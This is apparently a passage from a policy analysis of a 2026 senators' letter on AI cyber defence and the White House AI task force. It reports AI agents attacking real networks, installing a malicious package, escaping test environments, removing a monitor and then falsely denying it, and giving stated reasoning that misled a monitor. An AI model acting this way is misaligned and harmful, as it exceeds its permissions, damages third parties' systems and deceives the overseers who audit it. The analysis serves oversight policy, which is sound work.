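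**Supply-chain checks.** Comparing files can confirm that the supplier is running the model it approved, but cannot detect a hidden trigger in that model, which was the concern about Qwen. The check is more useful for ordinary software. The fifteen systems that installed Mythos 5's malicious package might have avoided it if they had accepted only approved packages.

**Independent testing.** Anthropic's own pre-release tests had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. It later built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, in which that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour on a real network is uncertain. Outside testers would face the same difficulty. They would also need to publish their results, and in June the Office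 of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports that the government had told NIST's centre to stop publishing its findings.

**Audits.** An auditor needs durable logs that separate what a person intended from what the agent did, as Kotz writes in a summary of two industry coalitions' comments to NIST. The logs also have to be complete. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of records, one of which documented the fourth break-in.

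The auditor could also test the engineer by mixing 20 faulty patches with the agent's real ones. Even if the engineer rejected all 20, she might still miss up to 14% of such patches, at 95% confidence.

Who does the audit also matters. At a summer hearing, Cantwell criticised letting companies certify themselves, which she said "certainly hasn't worked out in aviation" (Senate Commerce Committee transcript, 2026). Anthropic has given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation. A small supplier could hardly afford to support a similar investigation, and the Technology Policy Institute notes that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms.

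### Why "explainable" is the hardest to test

A tester can observe whether an agent reaches the internet or installs a patch, but nobody can directly observe why it did so. NIST's 2021 report includes accuracy among its principles, meaning that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its result. But a language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with why it acted.

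Anthropic was misled in this way. In July it said that its models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, as they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. It now thinks it "should have avoided making such strong claims". Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the record and gave it clearer evidence that the internet was real. That should have changed the model's behaviour if the stated belief had been driving the attack, but the behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would also have missed the incident because it accepted the same written reasoning.

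A tester could run a similar experiment on the supplier's agent. Suppose the agent says its patch rejects oversized images because they overwrite memory. The tester changes the program so that oversized images are harmless, then gives the agent the same task. If the new patch still rejects them and the agent gives the same reason, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. The test covers only one reason for one decision, and the tester would need to run it many times because the agent's answers vary. NIST would also have to decide how often an agent's explanations must pass.

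NIST could start with the easier requirement that an agent accurately report what it did. When OpenAI's agent denied removing the monitor, anyone could have shown that the denial was false by comparing the program before and after.

### Speed and control

Cantwell and Rounds want the two priorities to "advance together", but tight limits can slow an agent whose main advantage is speed. How much a limit hinders defence depends on what kind it is. In Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor says that White House restrictions have made models harder to use for defence. Anthropic had added a safeguard that it said would reject some "benign requests". A repair agent is especially likely to trigger such safeguards, because it has to build something like an attack to prove that a flaw is real. Isolation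 lets it do that safely, so the senators are right to emphasise the agent's environment and permissions.

Human approval adds little delay for the hospital at first. If the engineer takes an hour to review a patch that needs 20 days to install, she adds 0.2% to the wait. But the work grows with the number of patches. At half an hour each, reviewing 1,400 patches in a month would take 700 hours, the full-time work of more than four people. If the supplier doesn't hire them, the engineer will probably start approving patches without reading them.

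During an attack, even a short wait for an engineer's approval may be too long. Some Artex intrusions reached administrator-level access in under three hours, and a request to an engineer who sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. could go unanswered for eight. The supplier could let the agent add a temporary filter by itself, because a filter is easy to remove, and have a separate program remove it if incoming prescriptions drop sharply. The engineer would still review the permanent patch in the morning.

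## The task force and its power to act

The senators want Clayton's task force to produce a plan for the tools, the standards and the grand challenge. Trump set up the task force without Congress, so it can use only the money and legal powers its members already have. None of the officials publicly named as members runs CISA or NIST, the two agencies that would do most of the work.

### Mandate and members

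Trump announced the task force on social media on 4 October 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026), he told it to coordinate federal work so that the United States keeps its lead in AI and Americans benefit. He also told it to consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its mandate is much broader than cyber defence, so the senators are asking Clayton to prioritise one part of it.

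Accounts of the membership differ. The Associated Press and Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* list four people: Clayton; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources department. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) adds the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and Trump's former AI czar, David Sacks.

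The lists are compatible if the four lead a larger committee. *Trump AI task force leaders to meet on Thursday, vice chair says* (Rozen, 2026) supports this reading. Kupor, a vice chair, told Reuters that the four leaders would meet on 8 October and that he expected the full committee to meet the following week.

The Justice Department has a separate unit that is also called the Super Intelligence Task Force. It began work in early November, and its job is to stop "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology, according to Bonk's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The senators addressed their letter to Clayton, who does not run that unit.

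CISA's absence drew criticism as soon as Trump named the leaders. Experts warned in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that without CISA the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure. Kupor, who leads the task force's committee on critical infrastructure, said in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) that he would first seek views from the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries. His list did not include hospitals, water companies or small businesses, which have the fewest people to install patches.

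### The 120-day limit

Ruberry reports that the task force has 120 days to complete a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's responsibilities. The better-supported deadline is 12 February 2027, which agrees with the White House's account of the task force's first official meeting. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counts the 120 days from that meeting, on 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter. Counting from Trump's announcement would make the deadline 1 February.

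The 120-day limit appears to apply to the task force itself as well as its report. According to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026), the White House said the meeting had formally established the group for 120 days. The task force may therefore end in February unless Trump extends it.

The senators wrote on the 33rd day, with 87 left. Clayton could draw up a plan in that time but could not run the grand challenge. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge took two years, and even a six-month trial in 40 hospitals, started on the day of the letter, would end in mid-May. The plan would have to name a permanent agency to take over, but the senators don't propose one.

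### The accord with AI companies

In late September, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord. The companies would in effect police their own development of AI. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that six developers of advanced models are working with the White House on the accord, and that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

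Clayton knows this approach from finance, because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020. American stockbrokers have an industry body, supervised by the SEC, that writes rules and fines members who break them. Federal law requires nearly all brokers to belong, so they can't escape a fine by resigning and carrying on as before. Without such a law, an AI industry body could only expel a company that refused to pay.

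Trump has called the accord "morally binding", and existing law may also give it some legal force. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, so a developer that publicly promised to report break-ins and then hid one might face a case. Curi reports that Kupor and other officials also expect securities law to deter companies, because outside audits and direct reports to the board would make it hard for directors to deny problems. If directors knew a model kept escaping its test environment and told investors that it didn't, the investors could sue.

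Even a strong accord would do little for the senators' first priority. It covers companies that develop advanced models, but most of the delay in protection comes from maintainers with too many reports and understaffed hospitals. It could do more for the second priority, because the developers of the models behind defensive agents could promise to report misbehaviour sooner.

### What the task force has done

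The task force set up three committees at the October meeting. Michael leads the one on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross lead a working group on the accord. Reuters reports that Michael's work includes designing a system for AI laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's safeguards).

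The task force also commissioned the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study AI risks. The study covers three subjects: cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group's first case concerned the behaviour of an Anthropic test model, which had submitted visa applications. The four leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrections "will not be tolerated". The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so the warning rested on the accord and any existing law that applied.

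On 12 November, five days before the letter, the task force discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to describe AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Better reports would help with a problem seen in Japan, where victims' records seldom showed whether attackers had used AI.

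But the task force can't remove the legal risk of reporting attacks by itself. Officials could promise not to punish a company for what it reports, but only Congress can stop a customer from suing it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from such lawsuits, for example when a water company sends CISA the addresses an attack on its network came from. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, notes that the law was due to expire in December 2026.

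### Whether a national strategy is what is missing

Cantwell and Rounds write that the country has the expertise and that "what is missing is a coordinated national strategy". They do not mention the June executive order, which set up much of the coordination they want.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. The order encourages developers to give the government and certain critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

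Early access lets defenders look for flaws in their own systems before criminals get the same model, but it lasts only 30 days, and the hospital would have waited 101 days for protection from PHP2Shell. If someone found a similar flaw on the first day of early access, the hospital would remain exposed for 71 days after the model's release. With the 90 days of early access in the drafts, it would still have been exposed for 11 days.

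Trump's order also created a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI finds, which appears to have been named Gold Eagle by July. *Gold Eagle* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an AI-backed clearinghouse that would pool reports of flaws across American critical infrastructure, rank them and coordinate the repairs. This is close to part of the senators' first priority. The grand challenge should use Gold Eagle if it works. Otherwise, Clayton needs to know why it doesn't before he sets up something similar.

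The way the White House divided the work better supports the senators' premise. Trump put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the National Cyber Director and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security got consulting roles, although they have much of the government's cyber expertise. The Commerce Department runs voluntary reviews of new models. Curi also describes rival camps within the administration. Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael are wary of slowing companies down.

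The administration has several coordinators, who disagree about how much the government should do. Another plan would help only if it settled who is in charge. The agencies also have problems that coordination would not solve.

**The National Cyber Director.** Congress created this office in 2021 to advise the president on cyber policy and coordinate the agencies' work. Cairncross therefore already has, by law, much of the job the senators want Clayton to do. He mainly lacks authority, because he can advise and persuade but can't command CISA or the Treasury. In September he urged organisations to concentrate on security basics (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). That was sensible advice, because the attackers in Japan mostly got in through outdated systems and faulty settings.

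The Department of Homeland Security, of which CISA is part, can order civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw by a set date, as it ordered them to remove DeepSeek's products, but it has no general power to order a hospital to do so. CISA also has a capacity problem. The senators want it to help many thousands of small organisations, which takes staff to answer the phone, visit and explain. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's "gutting of agencies" has undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI risks.

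NIST has the authority to write the standards the senators want and has begun some of the work. But the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* points out that no statute authorises NIST's testing centre, known as CAISI until the government renamed it CAISSI, and that the centre lacks appropriate funding. A future commerce secretary could therefore close it without asking Congress. The institute adds that federal salaries are capped at about $250,000, a fraction of what even a median AI specialist earns in industry. The institute is close to Trump's movement and the Brennan Center often criticises him, so their agreement that capacity is weak is hard to dismiss as partisan.

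The government may also have told the centre to stop publishing its test results, according to reports that Senator Budd's office raised in June. If so, the restriction is a serious obstacle to the letter's plan, because a hospital choosing between two defensive tools needs to see how well each performed. Lifting it would require no money or legislation, so it would be an easy first step for the task force to recommend.

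Kupor could help with the staff shortage. His office oversees federal hiring and can let agencies recruit for scarce skills without the usual lengthy competition. CISA or NIST might then hire a security engineer months sooner, although he could not match OpenAI's pay.

The senators' premise is therefore partly right. The government lacks a single, settled plan, but its agencies also lack staff, money and, in some cases, authority. These shortages matter more than the lack of a plan in the exposure window after a patch comes out.

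### What a letter can compel

A letter from two senators has no legal force, so Clayton could ignore it. A Senate committee can subpoena documents or testimony, but Cantwell, as ranking member, can't issue a subpoena alone, and Rounds chairs only a subcommittee. Officials usually answer such letters anyway, because senators vote on their agencies' budgets and can question them at hearings. Rounds can also propose the letter's ideas as amendments to the annual defence bill, which his committee writes.

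Clayton could carry out some of the requests at once, while others need the president or Congress.

| Request | What officials could do now | What would need Congress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bring agencies and companies together | Clayton can invite them | Nothing |
| Choose a grand challenge and assign agencies to it | Trump can order it within the agencies' existing powers | Money beyond current budgets |
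| Write standards for defensive tools and agents | NIST can write voluntary ones | A larger budget; a general duty on companies to comply |
| Spread the tools to hospitals, utilities and small businesses | CISA can give advice | Large grants for staff and equipment |
| Specify the authorities the plan needs | The task force can list them | Any new legal power |

Michael, one of the task force's leaders, could start a modest version of the grand challenge for defence contractors without a new law. He already oversees DARPA, which ran the nearest precedent, and a 2010 law lets federal agencies hold prize competitions if they have the money.

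Contractors are also the easiest private companies to bind. The Pentagon already writes one of NIST's security standards, SP 800-171, into contracts with companies that handle sensitive but unclassified military information. A contractor has to follow it or risk losing the work. The Pentagon could do the same with a new standard for defensive agents. A hospital with no such contract could ignore the standard unless a regulator or Congress made it compulsory.

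Hospitals would also need money. Suppose a second server, which takes over during a restart, would cost $100,000 and cut a hospital's 20-day wait by a week. Buying one for each of 1,000 small hospitals would cost $100 million. Nobody on the task force could spend that sum unless Congress had provided money for such a purpose. The same would be true of Operation Patchlight's $1 billion in grants for better tools.

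The timing makes this harder. The law requires the president to send Congress his next budget by 1 February 2027, eleven days before the task force's time runs out, though presidents often miss that date. That budget covers the year beginning in October 2027, so unless Congress approved money separately, new funds would arrive more than ten months after the letter. Clayton would have to give the White House his cost estimates well before he finished the plan.

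### Whether an intelligence chief should lead

The best argument for Clayton is that his ordinary job resembles this one. He has to get many intelligence agencies, each with its own budget and rivalries, to work together, and Curi reports that officials expect him to bring the same cohesion to AI policy. He also sees secret information about foreign attackers. If an intelligence agency learns that a foreign state is preparing to attack a type of water pump controller, Clayton can help get a warning to the companies that use it.

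But the companies may not want to tell him much in return. Most critical infrastructure is privately owned, and a water company that calls CISA expecting help from a civilian agency may hesitate to give details of its network to the country's intelligence chief. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) raised doubts about the task force's expertise and partnerships the day after Trump announced it. The November discussion about legal fears suggests that getting companies to report attacks was a problem.

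There is also a conflict of interest, because the official in charge of closing flaws quickly would lead the intelligence agencies, which use undisclosed vulnerabilities to spy on foreign targets. Suppose the grand challenge uncovers a flaw in a router used by both American hospitals and a foreign ministry. Telling the maker would protect the hospitals, but the NSA would lose a way into the ministry's network once the ministry installed the patch. The government has a formal process for deciding such cases, and civilian departments take part, but the official would still hold both roles.

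The challenge's designers could reduce this conflict by having participants report every flaw directly to the software's maintainers, with a sealed copy to NIST. The intelligence agencies would then be unable to delay a report. They might still object, and Clayton would have to decide whether to support them.

These objections are stronger against Clayton running the programme than against him drawing up the plan. Getting the Treasury, the Pentagon and Commerce to agree on who does what requires someone they will listen to, and he reports directly to the president. The daily work with hospitals and utilities requires trust and technical help, which CISA is better placed to offer if it has the staff. The senators divide the work similarly, giving NIST the standards and CISA a part in spreading the tools. Their case would be stronger if they had also asked for CISA to join the task force.

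### What earlier appeals achieved

Other members of Congress had sent at least three similar appeals to the administration in the year before the November letter.

| Date | From | To | Request | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Senators Hassan (Democrat) and Ernst (Republican) | Cairncross | Lead the government's preparations for AI-enabled attacks | White House meeting on AI in federal cyber defence, 11 March 2026 |
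| 13 May 2026 | 35 House members from both parties | Cairncross | Prepare for a surge of vulnerabilities found by AI | The June order, 20 days later, then Gold Eagle |
| 4 August 2026 | Five Democratic senators | Six senior officials, including Cairncross | Work with Congress on a clear public framework for advanced AI | The voluntary accord in September and the task force in October |

Friedman (2025) reports in *Senators urge NCD Cairncross to lead in coordinating government response* that Hassan and Ernst cited Anthropic's report on the Claude espionage campaign. The White House meeting three months later was about how federal agencies could use AI to detect and respond to attacks. But the *Readout of the White House Convening on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the work to the President's Management Agenda, the administration's programme for running the government, so the senators'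 letter may have had nothing to do with it.

The May appeal came closest to getting what it asked for. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan* reports that the group, led by Representatives Bob Latta and Doris Matsui, wanted Cairncross to bring agencies and companies together before the reports of flaws arrived. Gold Eagle does much of that, but the appeal probably deserves only a little of the credit. Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the White House was already considering executive action when the appeal arrived, and that internal disagreements had delayed that action. Trump also gave the lead to the Treasury, although the House members had asked Cairncross to act.

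The August appeal was less successful. The five Democrats argued that a clear public framework would protect national security and give companies and allies confidence (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). They hoped the administration would work with Congress on it. The accord that followed was a voluntary agreement between the White House and companies, and the task force did not discuss legislation at its first official meeting.

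Three appeals are too few to establish a pattern, but the administration acted most fully on the one that matched something it was already preparing. That is mildly encouraging for Cantwell and Rounds, because the task force had discussed attacks on critical infrastructure five days before they wrote and already needs a report by February. It could fairly easily adopt their request for a plan with milestones. The large sums and new legal powers would be harder, because Kupor has argued against fixed rules and the administration prefers companies to police themselves.

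The list of recipients also supports the senators' complaint about coordination, because even members of Congress did not seem sure who was in charge. Within a year, members seeking action on closely related problems wrote to the National Cyber Director twice, then to six officials at once, and then to the Director of National Intelligence.

### Responses to the letter

Clayton had not commented when Greig and Smalley reported on the letter on 18 November. Two days later, Miller still described it as an appeal for White House action. A few days of silence is weak evidence that Clayton had rejected the request, because officials often take weeks to answer Congress and sometimes answer privately.

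*House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in early December, House Democrats signalled they would investigate AI companies and seek new regulations after models hacked real systems during tests. Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. Neither party was responding to Cantwell and Rounds, and the dispute was closer to their October letter about AI laboratories than to their November request for help with ordinary software.
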